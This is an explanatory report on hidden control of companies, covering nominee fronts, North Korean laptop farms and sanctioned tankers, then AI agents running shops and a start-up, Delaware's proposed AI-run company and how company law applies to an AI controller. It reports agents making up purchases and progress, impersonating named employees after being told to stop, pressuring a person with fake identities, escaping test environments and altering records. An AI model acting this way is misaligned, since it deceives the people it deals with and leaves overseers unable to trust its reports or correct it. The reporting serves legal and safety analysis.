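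The Wangs' companies made the workers look like the staff of genuine American businesses and received the employers' payments in company bank accounts. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) reports that these companies had no staff and did no business of their own. Millions of dollars still came into their accounts, and much of it then went to people overseas. A bank that compared the payments with the company's size might well have asked who was doing the work.

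*Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, on why employers noticed so little. The Wangs' workers looked like ordinary domestic staff because they had "a US person, a US address, and a front company" behind them. Barnhart added that recruitment agencies increasingly vouch for such workers unknowingly and claim to have checked their backgrounds. An employer who relies on the agency may then believe that two firms have checked the worker, although neither has met him.

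The employers reported at least $3 million in losses, including legal fees and network repairs. In early 2024 someone overseas also accessed a defence contractor's systems over several weeks and obtained export-controlled technical data.

In April 2026 a Boston court sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months. They and the other facilitators had earned nearly $700,000 between them. Prosecutors had charged eight more people, but AFP's *US jails men over IT worker ploy funding North Korea weapons* reported that all eight were still at large outside the United States.

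That September, agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. On 13 October the Justice Department (2026) announced an indictment and two arrests, while the FBI said 14 people had been charged. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that both arrested men are US citizens. Prosecutors accuse them of helping a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states. They also say that another American, whom they have not charged, ran a shell company that helped the scheme. The department did not say whether the arrests came from the Texas raids.

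These prosecutions mostly reach the local helpers. Only two of the ten people charged in the Wang case are in prison, and the authorities arrested two of the 14 charged in October. Lu Zhang, the director in the New Zealand arms case, was likewise the person the authorities could reach. A nine-year sentence should deter anyone thinking of hosting laptops for a fee. It affects the workers abroad less, since they lose some jobs and equipment and have to find another host.

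A stricter identity check, such as comparing each new employee's face with a passport, would make a stolen identity much harder to use. But Greig notes that some workers buy identities instead of stealing them. An American who has sold the use of his name could pass the check himself and then let someone else do the job. The Justice Department also advises employers to watch for unusual logins, which might reveal a change of worker after the check.

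The scheme could start without AI tools. The Wang operation began around 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and relied on stolen identities, laptops and paid helpers. Its success shows that many employers learned little about remote workers from their work.

### Tankers and their cargo

The owner of an oil tanker can be hard to identify. Shipowners commonly put each vessel in a separate company, which lawfully stops one ship's debts from falling on the others. The same practice helps people who carry sanctioned oil. If a government puts the company that owns a tanker on a sanctions list, the people behind it can transfer the ship to a new company and may also change its name and flag, but the ship keeps the same identification number for life.

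The United States therefore lists ships as well as companies and people. ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) reports that OFAC sanctioned more than 30 people, entities and vessels in one action in late February 2026. Some were part of Iran's "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry its oil in breach of sanctions, and others belonged to networks that bought parts for its weapons. A listed ship stays under sanctions when its owner changes, so the Treasury does not have to find each new shell company first.

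Prosecutors can also try to seize the oil itself. In April 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington let the government continue its attempt to seize more than 700,000 barrels from two tankers. *DC Circ. Won't Ax US Bid To Seize Iranian Oil* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the tankers had links to Iran's state oil company and that the judges rejected a Turkish company's claim to own the oil.

A case against a cargo or a building can succeed even if the person who gave the orders is abroad or unknown. It also forces anyone who wants the property back to come forward and explain why it is theirs. But such a case can't reach a controller who owns nothing, and neither can India's clause on untraceable payers.

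### How investigators found the link

Successful fronts rarely appear in court records, so these cases can't show how often each kind of evidence exposes a front. They suggest that a front is easiest to detect when money or assets have to move. OFAC found Heritage Trust because of a planned share transfer, and the North Korean workers needed somewhere to receive their wages. A company that held the same shares for twenty years would give investigators fewer chances to detect it.

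The laptop farms existed only because employers issued company computers. If employers had let the workers use their own, Chapman would not have had stacks of labelled machines in her home. Investigators would still have had the payments as evidence, but payments are easier to disguise than a house full of laptops, because a bank account can be opened in another name.

Fronts also keep records because they can't easily operate without them. Chapman had to know which laptop belonged to which worker, and GVA had to tell Gadzhiev what it was proposing to sell. A front can still destroy such records.

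Leaked files exposed the people behind Luther Denis's firms in the Seychelles, but none of the four cases is publicly known to have begun that way. In the GVA case, OFAC was alerted in April 2021, possibly by an informant.

| Front | Kind of evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Assa Corporation | Ownership and payment records; the first lead is not given | Bank Melli still controlled Assa after 1995 and, prosecutors alleged, received income from the building |
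| Prosperity Investments and Heritage Trust | A lead from an undisclosed source, then messages and company files | GVA consulted Kerimov's nephew about sales that the trust's fiduciary had to approve |
| Christina Chapman's laptop farm | Physical traces | Notes on the laptops matched each stolen identity with an employer |
| The Wangs' shell companies | Bank records and physical traces | Companies with no staff received wages and sent much of the money abroad |
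| Suspected laptop farms in Texas | Physical traces | Agents found about 187 devices that the authorities say North Korean workers used |
| Owners of the two tankers' cargo | Links between the ships and Iran's state oil company | The oil could be Iranian even though a Turkish company claimed it |

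## What AI systems have done in business, and where a human is still required

The hidden controllers in those cases were people and governments. There appears to be no documented case of an AI system secretly running companies through nominees. A well-hidden case would not be on record, but that is no reason to assume one exists. People have, however, openly put AI agents in charge of small businesses, and the results show how much of Mr Voss's role an agent can already take on.

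### The office shop

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff, over the messaging service Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Its email tool reached only Andon Labs, an AI safety company that restocked the shop and posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

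Claudius lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It gave discounts to almost anyone who pressed for one and sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send their money to an account that did not exist. It also described a conversation with an invented Andon Labs employee, claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic couldn't explain what had triggered these claims.

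Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Humans still approved every purchase, because Anthropic had deliberately given Claudius no way to pay.

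Anthropic also installed a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspected that the shop made money despite Cash's management. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

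Some of those mistakes were plans that would have broken the law, and a human stopped each one. The two agents were ready to agree on a price months ahead for a large purchase of onions, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. Claudius also offered a staff member a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Before Cash took up the post, staff voted on a name for the new chief executive. They confused Claudius into announcing that a colleague named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the experiment had to step in and appoint Cash as planned. Wall Street Journal reporters, who took over a version of the shop, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If Mr Voss, who worries that Ms Reed might turn disloyal, replaced her judgment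 with an agent's, he would have to worry that a stranger could talk the agent into taking orders.

Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. But ten months later, speaking on stage about the vending machine, its co-founder Lukas Petersson said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better," as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

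Fortune magazine tested another of the company's agents, Vendo, before that event. About 25 journalists asked it to buy supplies for a conference and tried to trip it up. Vendo recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before. It did reject a forged letter on hotel notepaper that claimed to authorise a purchase, and it refused when a member of staff told it to shut down and hand over to a human. That refusal may have been correct, since the person was a customer and not the agent's operator, but a company run this way depends on the agent being able to tell the two apart.

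### A boutique in San Francisco

Andon Labs moved on to a real shop in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude. Luna chose the shop's name (Andon Market), logo, interior and stock of books, candles and art prints. It advertised for staff on the job site Indeed, interviewed the applicants and hired two.

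The founders told reporters that they had signed the lease themselves and helped with permits, which the agent found difficult. Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna did not tell the two recruits at the start of their interviews that their only boss would be an AI system. It also scheduled nobody to work on opening day, though it found someone at the last minute.

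In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late repeatedly, had left the shop unattended and had bought snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew permission. Luna had let this go on for months because the staff handbook, which it had written, was no longer in its memory. It acted only after people at Andon Labs reminded it of the handbook. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought the humans seemed to have led Luna to the decision.

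By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and a visiting reporter from SFGate found no other customers. He wrote that humans still had to approve any decision Luna made. One of the clerks, quoted by Slashdot from another magazine, felt that he was more or less running the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He called it a decent manager, but sometimes ignored its instructions because he didn't want to leave the shop floor.

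An AI system can't own anything under current law, so Luna doesn't own Andon Market, although the shop's website describes it as the owner. Petersson's claim that his agents run businesses without human decision-makers is closer to the truth, at least for decisions such as which candles to sell. But Andon Labs pays the staff and the rent, monitors the agent and can overrule it. A landlord or employee with a claim would know to sue Andon Labs.

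### A café in Stockholm

The company's next agent, Mona, used a Google model to run a café in Stockholm with a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers, advertised for baristas and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It was much worse at ordering, buying 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. By May the café had sales of more than $5,700 and less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah, although much of the spending was on one-off setup costs.

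Mona got the seating permit through a police website that did not ask for BankID, the electronic ID Swedes use to sign in to banks and public services. The police sent back Mona's first application, which included a sketch of a street the agent had never seen. The programmer Willison (2026) objects that the officials and suppliers who dealt with such errors never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a human should check anything an agent sends to outsiders.

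Mona signed its emails to the alcohol licensing department with an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human. The company told it to stop, but it then did the same with another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This is the closest any of these trials came to using a human front. However, the two employees hadn't agreed to it, so they were more like the Americans whose identities the North Korean programmers stole than like Ms Reed.

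In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described a more troubling episode. Agents in a test had used fake identities to pressure a real person who maintains software that others use. Neither episode involved control of a company, but both show that agents will sometimes present themselves as people when that seems useful, even if nobody has told them to hide an owner.

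### A start-up with one human executive

*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, which the journalist Evan Ratliff set up to see how much of a company AI agents could run. He recorded the results for his podcast. Ratliff and an agent called Kyle were joint chief executives. Other agents ran sales, technology and personnel, each with its own email address, phone number and Slack account.

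The agents produced a working prototype of an app within three months, but only when Ratliff gave them a tight structure. Left alone, they generally stopped working. He estimated that they made up about a tenth of what they told him, including a seven-figure investment that never arrived and a report of improved performance when nobody had done any development. False claims like these then stayed in the agents' memory as facts. When he joked about a company outing, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and used up $30 of computing credit before he stopped them.

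One agent dismissed the company's human intern by voicemail and then messaged her as if she still worked there. LinkedIn, which bans automated accounts, soon removed all the agents' profiles except Kyle's, which gained over 300 connections before LinkedIn removed that one too. By May 2026 the company had some users but no income.

Kyle had also invented a Stanford degree for himself, so an investor who met only Kyle online might have believed that a man with that degree ran the firm. In reality, Ratliff was spending his days checking which of his colleagues' reports were true. Newer models will probably need less checking, given how much Claudius improved within a year. But a secret AI controller would have nobody like Ratliff or Andon Labs to correct its mistakes, and none of these trials tested an agent for long without such correction.

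### Services that handle the paperwork

An agent running Alder would need an account to pay from. In April 2026 a San Francisco firm called Meow launched a service that it says lets an agent form a company, get a tax number, open a business bank account, issue cards and pay contractors, all from one typed instruction. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* reports that by default the agent can't move money on its own, because of transfer limits, two-factor authentication and human approvers. The account application also includes the usual identity checks. An agent has no passport, so it has to complete these checks with a person's details.

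In September Andon Labs announced Pion, which gives other people's agents the email, phone, banking and browser access that Andon's own businesses use. Andon says Pion is designed to run any company fully autonomously, but so far it is a research preview with a waiting list. Agents don't need a special service to hire people, since Luna and Mona recruited through ordinary job sites.

ClawBank made the boldest claim in May 2026, when it announced that its agent Manfred had formed an Ohio company by itself. ClawBank has an interest in being believed. State records could confirm that the company exists, but not who or what filled in the form.

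The records would also contain names. Ohio requires a company to appoint a statutory agent, a resident or a business with an address in the state, to receive legal papers. If the company wants a federal tax number, the Internal Revenue Service requires it to name a human being as the "responsible party" who controls it. Somebody also had to run Manfred and let it use the tools it needed. So even if Manfred did all the paperwork "by itself", people would still have been involved. Doing the paperwork also wouldn't show that Manfred controlled the company, since an accountant's clerk can form a company without help and not control it.

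### Where the law requires a human

An AI system doesn't have to be a legal person to run a business, because the company already is one. Alder can sign the lease and owe the wages no matter who makes its decisions. The law requires a human at a few points.

- **The board.** Section 155 requires a UK company to have at least one human director, while Delaware's corporation statute requires all of them to be human. Australia allows only individuals aged 18 or over. An AI system can't fill a spare seat on a British board either, because the other directors must still be legal persons.
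- **Identity verification.** New UK directors must pass the Companies House check.
- **Tax registration.** The American rule on responsible parties applies to nearly every business that needs a federal tax number.
- **The bank account.** A bank will want a human name for its customer checks.

These rules make somebody available to sign and to be sued, but they don't require the decisions to be that person's own. Ms Reed satisfies all of them for Mr Voss, and she could do the same for an AI agent that emailed her the contracts to sign.

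The strict Delaware rule also has a large gap, because it applies to corporations but not to limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC, an American type of company whose owners are called members, needs no board. Its operating agreement, a private contract, can set out almost any way of making decisions.

### The company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, saw that flexibility as a way to remove the human altogether. Yampolskiy (2018) quotes his method in *Human Indignity*. One person forms an LLC and becomes its only member. The operating agreement commits the company to act as software determines. The member then withdraws, leaving a company that has no members and still follows the software. Bayern's example was a program that runs a Bitcoin vending machine business.

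Although the software never becomes a legal person, it decides how the LLC uses its rights, which has much the same effect. The LLC can own property, make contracts, hire lawyers and form more LLCs controlled by software. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, called the results algorithmic entities and thought them dangerous. Neither prison nor the disapproval of colleagues or family deters a program, and if a court closed one such company, copies elsewhere could continue operating. LoPucki noted that some jurisdictions form a company within an hour for as little as $70.

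He also listed reasons someone might launch one, from curiosity and philanthropy to terrorism. The most ordinary is to avoid liability. A person gives the software a general aim, such as making money, then gives up control and lets it choose the means.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, points out that Bayern's method doesn't require the software to be intelligent. It could be a few lines of code or a random number generator. He means this as a warning about giving legal rights to trivial programs. It also makes the idea less alarming, because an LLC run by a random number generator would soon run out of money.

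The legal obstacle is the last step, which leaves the company without members. LLC statutes commonly dissolve such a company. Delaware's does so unless a new member joins within a set period, so the method depends on finding a state whose law lets the operating agreement prevent dissolution. John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run by an AI agent without any human in charge, but a court could still refuse to uphold one. A British company would break section 155 if it tried this.

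The LLC also has a practical problem with its bank, which will want to know who owns it and is likely to close the account if told that nobody does. A founder who really has withdrawn can't help when that happens. If he still adjusts the software's aims or collects its profits, the LLC is just another front company and he is its hidden controller.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Nay's company is now working with the state of Delaware on a lawful version. He and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced it in July 2026. They aim to "wrap AI in legal form", so that anyone harmed has a known company to sue (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*).

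Under the draft bill described in Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an AI agent would manage an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would need no directors, executives or staff. Its one member, a human or another company, would have to supply enough capital. Beyond that, the member would be liable for its debts only if the member left the AIC short of capital or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law.

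AICs could exist only inside a supervised trial, which Delaware calls a regulatory sandbox. The sandbox would last 30 months, and most individual tests would be limited to 24 months. The law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would decide who gets in.

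Before an AIC starts trading, its operator would have to build limits on the company's activities into the agent. The agent would have to check each planned action against those limits and keep a detailed log. The AIC would have to tell everyone it deals with that it is an authorised test company and that the state doesn't endorse it, and explain how to complain. It could carry on any lawful business except banking. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. Because much of the law depends on what somebody knew or intended, the draft also contains presumptions about what the AI knew and intended. Fasken thinks it is uncertain how these would work.

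Critics mostly attack the limit on the member's liability. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about outsourcing liability. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that the most likely result was an overly generous shield that nobody had properly justified. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports Baker's view and that of James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee. Comer wrote to Delaware's governor that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, and he raised the possibility of federal legislation.

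An ordinary company already protects its owners from its debts, but it also has directors who can lose their savings, their reputations or their liberty. Without anyone in that position, the public has to rely on the company's capital for protection, and a victim whose loss exceeds it may have no one else to sue. Fasken asks whether riskier businesses should need more capital, insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. Until the state settles those questions, it is hard to say how much protection the public would have.

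Others doubt that the logs are reliable. During 2026 AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which agents escaped from test environments or ignored their instructions, and Fasken mentions agents that manipulated records. An agent that can alter its log can alter the evidence that inspectors rely on. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's subcommittee on the sandbox, as saying that the incidents concerned technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, while the state's sandbox is a set of rules. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is fair, but Delaware's rules depend on a record that the agent itself keeps. In a paper that WHYY obtained, Norm Ai executives concede that agents' behavior "may not be fully predictable".

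Delaware also has a financial motive. Company fees and taxes bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away. The Secretary of State has said income from AICs is part of the reasoning. Her department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai.

WHYY expects the legislature to consider the draft when it returns in January 2027. No date for a vote has been announced. Governor Matt Meyer wants to proceed, while State Senator Stephanie Hansen has said the recent incidents make her hesitant.

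Supporters argue that without an American home, AI-run businesses will move offshore and out of reach. An honest operator might well choose the sandbox, and a liquidator could learn more from its log than from Ms Reed. But a dishonest operator would have little reason to apply, because an AIC must first announce what it is, and the draft would still let him use an ordinary company with a nominee. Even inside the sandbox, if the member is another company, someone still has to trace who controls that company.

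### Argentina's plan and the states that want a ban

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has announced that he intends to create a much looser kind of company, though it is not yet law. AI would both own and operate the company, which would have low taxes, no regulation and its own choice of governance rules. Mint reports that it could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any. Delaware's version keeps a member who has put money in and who can lose the liability shield by misusing the company. Under Milei's version, there might be nobody behind the company, so a creditor would have no hidden owner to look for.

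Several American states, by contrast, have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals and natural features such as rivers. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

These measures prevent an AI system from holding rights or office in its own name. Bayern's LLC might survive a ban on AI personhood, because the legal person in his scheme is the LLC. The Ohio bill would be a bigger problem for it, since a court could well decide that software making all of a company's decisions is serving as its manager. Neither kind of law would obviously change anything at Alder if Ms Reed remained the director and signed whatever an agent sent her, because the agent would hold no office and own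 nothing.

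## Applying each legal test to an AI controller

Suppose an AI agent now does Mr Voss's job at Alder Trading. It emails Ms Reed the contracts to sign and the payments to release, and she follows its instructions. She may know that software writes the emails, or she may think they come from a man who never phones.

The legal position depends heavily on who is behind the agent. Its operator, whom we can call Mr Hale, may direct it closely, choosing which suppliers Alder pays and leaving the agent to write the emails. Or he may have told it a year ago to make money and have no idea what it has done since. There may also be no operator at all. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, cites work by Google DeepMind researchers on an "escaped AI", which acts beyond its owner's control, and an "orphan AI", whose principal has disappeared. Alder's agent would be an orphan if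 Mr Hale had died and it kept paying for its own computing from Alder's account.

No court appears to have decided a case like these. The conclusions about Alder are therefore inferences from rules that lawmakers wrote for people and companies, and a judge might decide differently.

### Is an AI system a "person"?

The agent's conduct fits the definition of a shadow director in section 251 of the Companies Act well, but the definition covers only a "person". Ms Reed is the only director, and she habitually follows the agent's instructions. The emails would be better evidence of this than most liquidators get.

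Chief Justice Andrew Bell considered the same problem in Australian law in a May 2026 lecture in memory of the company law scholar Harold Ford. A company can be a shadow director in Australia because a statute on interpretation makes a body corporate a person. No statute does the same for an AI bot, so his short answer was that a bot can't be a shadow director.

He was less sure that this is how things should be. The rule is meant to identify those, other than professional advisers, who have real influence over a company. He asked why a bot with that much influence should not be held to the standards the law expects of directors. He left the question open, having said earlier that a sitting judge may have to decide such matters in court. He also pointed out that an answer would have to settle how to hold a bot to account when it has no legal personality, and whether to sue the company that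 provides it, the company that uses it, or both. Whom to sue might depend on which company could configure the system and choose its data, and the provider might be in another country.

The UK definition leads to the same result. Under Schedule 1 to the *Interpretation Act 1978*, "person" includes "a body of persons corporate or unincorporate", wording that dates from 1889. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, explains in its glossary entry *person* that the term covers a natural person, a legal person and, for example, a partnership.

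The word "includes" leaves the list open, but a liquidator could argue only weakly that it covers software. The Act extends the definition beyond human beings to groups of persons, and an AI agent has no members. The definition also applies to many other statutes, so a judge who included AI agents to resolve one insolvency would unsettle the law on subjects unrelated to companies. In the *Holland* case, Lord Collins left a much smaller extension of directors' liability to Parliament.

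Winning the argument would also do the liquidator little good. A court could order the agent to contribute to Alder's assets, but the agent owns nothing. The court could also disqualify the agent from running companies, but another copy of the agent could email Ms Reed in its place the next day.

The law can reach an agent more easily if the agent works through a company of its own. Suppose it runs an American LLC of the kind Shawn Bayern described, and the emails come from the LLC. A body corporate is a person, so the LLC could be Alder's shadow director, and the liquidator could claim whatever the LLC owns.

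Veys's *The (partial) replacement of human directors by AI-systems* describes a "technique of incorporation", in which someone places an AI system in a company and that company becomes a director of another. Belgian law allows corporate directors but requires each to appoint a human as its permanent representative. A creditor would therefore again find a human in the boardroom, although that person might be in the same position as Ms Reed.

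### When the operator is the shadow director

If Mr Hale decides what Alder does and the agent only passes on his decisions, he is the shadow director. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, notes that the law already recognises a computer program as an instrument through which someone acts. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, compares it to a pen, whose slips bind the writer. Section 251 doesn't require Ms Reed to know whose directions she is following, so it shouldn't matter if she has never heard of Mr Hale. He doesn't have to decide everything, either. If he controls Alder's borrowing and lets the agent choose the stationery, he still has real influence over the company's affairs.

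The outcome is much harder to predict if Mr Hale started the agent and then did not monitor it. A claimant has to prove that the defendant told the directors how to act. Mr Hale told the agent to make money, but he never told Ms Reed to sign a lease and may not know that she exists.

The liquidator would argue that Mr Hale chose the agent, gave it its aim and left it running, so each email was his instruction even though he never read it. This argument has some force. If he had hired a human manager to run Alder through Ms Reed, the manager would be a shadow director and the creditors would have someone to sue. With an agent in that role, they have nobody to sue unless the court treats the agent's instructions as Mr Hale's.

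He would answer that section 251 requires a board accustomed to following *his* directions, and that he gave only one direction, long ago, to a machine rather than to the board. He could cite the Nuttall case, in which being in a position to act was not enough to make a man a director.

The outcome would probably depend on details such as how specific Mr Hale's instructions were. "Buy warehouses in Leeds and let them out" is closer to a direction to Alder's board than "make money" is. Monthly reports from the agent would also count against him, because if he read what it was doing in his name and let it continue, he would have done more than start a program.

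If the court found him to be a shadow director, his ignorance would not protect him much against a claim for wrongful trading. Section 214 covers what a director ought to have concluded as well as what he knew, and a director ought to look at the accounts. Ignorance would help him far more against a claim for dishonest assistance, which depends on what he actually knew.

Petrin identifies two real gaps in the law on AI. One arises when a wrong requires knowledge or intent and no human behind the system had either. The other arises when everyone took reasonable care and the harm was still unforeseeable. He thinks both are rare, because somebody has usually been careless in designing, testing, choosing or supervising the system.

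So far the courts have mostly focused on the organisation behind the software rather than the software itself. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. By the same reasoning, Alder could not disown a promise the agent made to a customer in its name. A US court allowed a claim that the company behind a chatbot owed a duty of care to a child who had died by suicide. An unpaid supplier would find it harder to sue Mr Hale for negligence, since English law seldom allows such claims for purely financial loss.

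The company that built the underlying model is a less likely target, because a developer that sells the same model to thousands of customers doesn't direct Alder's board in any ordinary sense. A firm that sold an agent specifically to run companies would face more risk. Petrin discusses an American case against Workday, whose software screened job applicants, in which the court indicated that a vendor may be liable to outsiders if its customers hand a core function to its tool. But that ruling rested on anti-discrimination law and may not extend beyond it.

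If there is no operator, Alder has no shadow director. It has no de facto director either, because that also has to be a person, however much of a director's work the agent does. The liquidator can still collect everything Alder owns, since the company's property is available to its creditors no matter who made the decisions, but he can seek anything more only from Ms Reed.

### Ms Reed's liability

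Ms Reed's own position hardly changes. Section 173 requires a director to exercise independent judgment, and she does not do that if she signs whatever she is sent. Petrin thinks a board might breach that section just by relying too heavily on AI advice.

Under the Australian rules that Bell discusses, directors may delegate their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person", so they cannot delegate them to an AI system. A separate rule presumes that a director who relied on expert advice acted reasonably, but only if the expert is a person and the director made her own assessment of the advice. Bell wondered how a director could assess an AI system's advice if nobody can find out what data the system drew on or how it reached its conclusion.

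None of this stops a director from using AI. Ms Reed may ask an agent for a cash-flow forecast, check it against Alder's bank statements and then decide whether the company can afford a lease. Petrin suggests that directors should use such advice in good faith, choose the system carefully and check that the question is within its competence. He adds that a director who ignores a widely used and clearly better tool may one day be in breach as well. In the first Australian judgment to consider directors' use of AI, Justice Lee wrote that boards should adopt formal policies "rather than just wink at informal 'shadow' use".

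Ms Reed can't sign the lease just because the agent told her to. She would be in breach even if the agent were usually right, since good instructions would not have excused Mr Taylor either.

Under an older rule from *Selangor*, a director who acts as an outsider's puppet is taken to know what the outsider knows. This rule is hard to apply when software gives the orders. If Mr Hale directs the agent, Ms Reed is taken to know what he knows, but if nobody directs it, a court would have to decide whether an AI agent *knows* anything. Suppose the agent arranges a payment that would be fraudulent if a human had arranged it, and Ms Reed is honestly unaware of this. A claimant who has to prove knowledge may then fail against her, and perhaps against Alder too, because UK law generally treats a company's state of mind as that of the humans who act for it. She would still be liable for carelessness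 and for failing to use her own judgment, because neither depends on what the agent knew.

She is also worse off in practice. Owners often promise to cover their nominees' losses. Ms Reed could enforce such a promise against Mr Hale, but the same promise from the agent would be worthless.

### A trust for software

Suppose Ms Reed now signs a declaration of trust over the Alder shares in favour of the agent, as she did for Mr Voss.

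A private trust for an AI agent would fail, because English law requires such a trust to have a beneficiary who can ask a court to enforce it, and an AI agent can't sue. The leading authority is *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), in which a woman had left property to a bishop for whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he approved of. Nobody could have sued the bishop to make him carry this out, so the trust was invalid and the property went to her family. Charitable trusts are an exception, because the Attorney General can enforce them. In some old cases judges also upheld trusts to look after particular animals, but later courts have been unwilling to add to these exceptions.

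Someone must still own the shares. When a trust fails, the property usually goes back to whoever provided it. If Mr Hale's money paid for the shares, they are probably his, so putting the agent's name on the deed would not have distanced him from Alder. If Ms Reed paid for them, they are hers, free of any trust. Ownership of a valuable business could therefore depend on who paid for the shares when the company was new, even if they cost only a pound.

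If the agent has no operator, it may be harder to say who owns the shares. If Mr Hale paid for them and has since died, they belong to his estate, and then to heirs who may never have heard of Alder. If he left no heirs, they go to the Crown. If the money came from an account that the agent had filled by trading, a court would have to work out whose account it was, and would not conclude that it was the agent's.

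The rest of the nominee's paperwork has similar defects. A contract needs two parties who can hold rights, so Ms Reed's promise to obey the agent is not a binding contract. A power of attorney authorises a person to act, and the agent is not a person in law. Mr Hale could enforce these documents if Ms Reed had made them with him, but if there is no operator, nobody can. If she emptied Alder's account, the agent could not ask a court for an injunction or instruct a solicitor in its own right. Alder could sue her, but she is its only director and, because the trust has failed, quite possibly its owner too.

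The agent would have to depend on practical control. It might hold the passwords to the bank account, or keep Ms Reed loyal by paying her each month. The undated resignation letter might even work, since anyone who has it can fill in a date and send it. But only a shareholder or a director could appoint her replacement, and she is the only shareholder and the only director. An AI controller without an operator would therefore be more exposed to a disloyal nominee than any human controller, and even Ferdinand Marcos's family could not get his money back from their nominee.

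### What a truthful register entry would say

The UK register of people with significant control can name only human beings and certain companies, so an AI agent could not appear there. What Alder should file instead depends on the operator.

If Mr Hale directs the agent, Alder should name him, because he actually exercises significant influence over the company, even though he does so through software. If the operator is a company, the usual rules on chains apply, which means looking for the humans who own or control it.

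If he set the agent going and doesn't know what it does, he probably isn't actually exercising influence. He may still be a PSC. If he paid for the shares and the trust for the agent failed, he holds 100 per cent of Alder. If Ms Reed agreed with him that she would follow the agent, he has a right to direct the company by giving the agent new instructions, and that right is enough even if he hasn't used it. His position is less clear if he only has the login. That gives him power over the software, but it is doubtful whether it gives him a *right* over Alder.

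If the AI had no operator, the truthful entry would probably name Ms Reed. The law treats a nominee's shares as held by the person she holds them for, and here there is no such person. If the shares are hers, she is a PSC with 100 per cent. She could verify her identity, file on time and make no false statement. A supplier who looked Alder up would see a small business that Ms Reed owns and runs, and the entry would be accurate.

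The result would be different if five fronts each held a fifth of the shares. If each followed the agent's emails without knowing about the others, they would have no joint arrangement, and none would hold more than 25 per cent. Alder could then truthfully state that it had no registrable person. Under the EU rules, a reader of the register would still find Ms Reed, listed as its senior managing official.

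All this assumes that Ms Reed knows the facts. If she has only had emails from "Mr Voss", she can't tell whether a person is behind them. The honest course would be to file the statement that Alder believes it has a registrable person but can't identify them. The statement would be wrong if there were no operator, but a supplier would learn more from it than from the correct entry.

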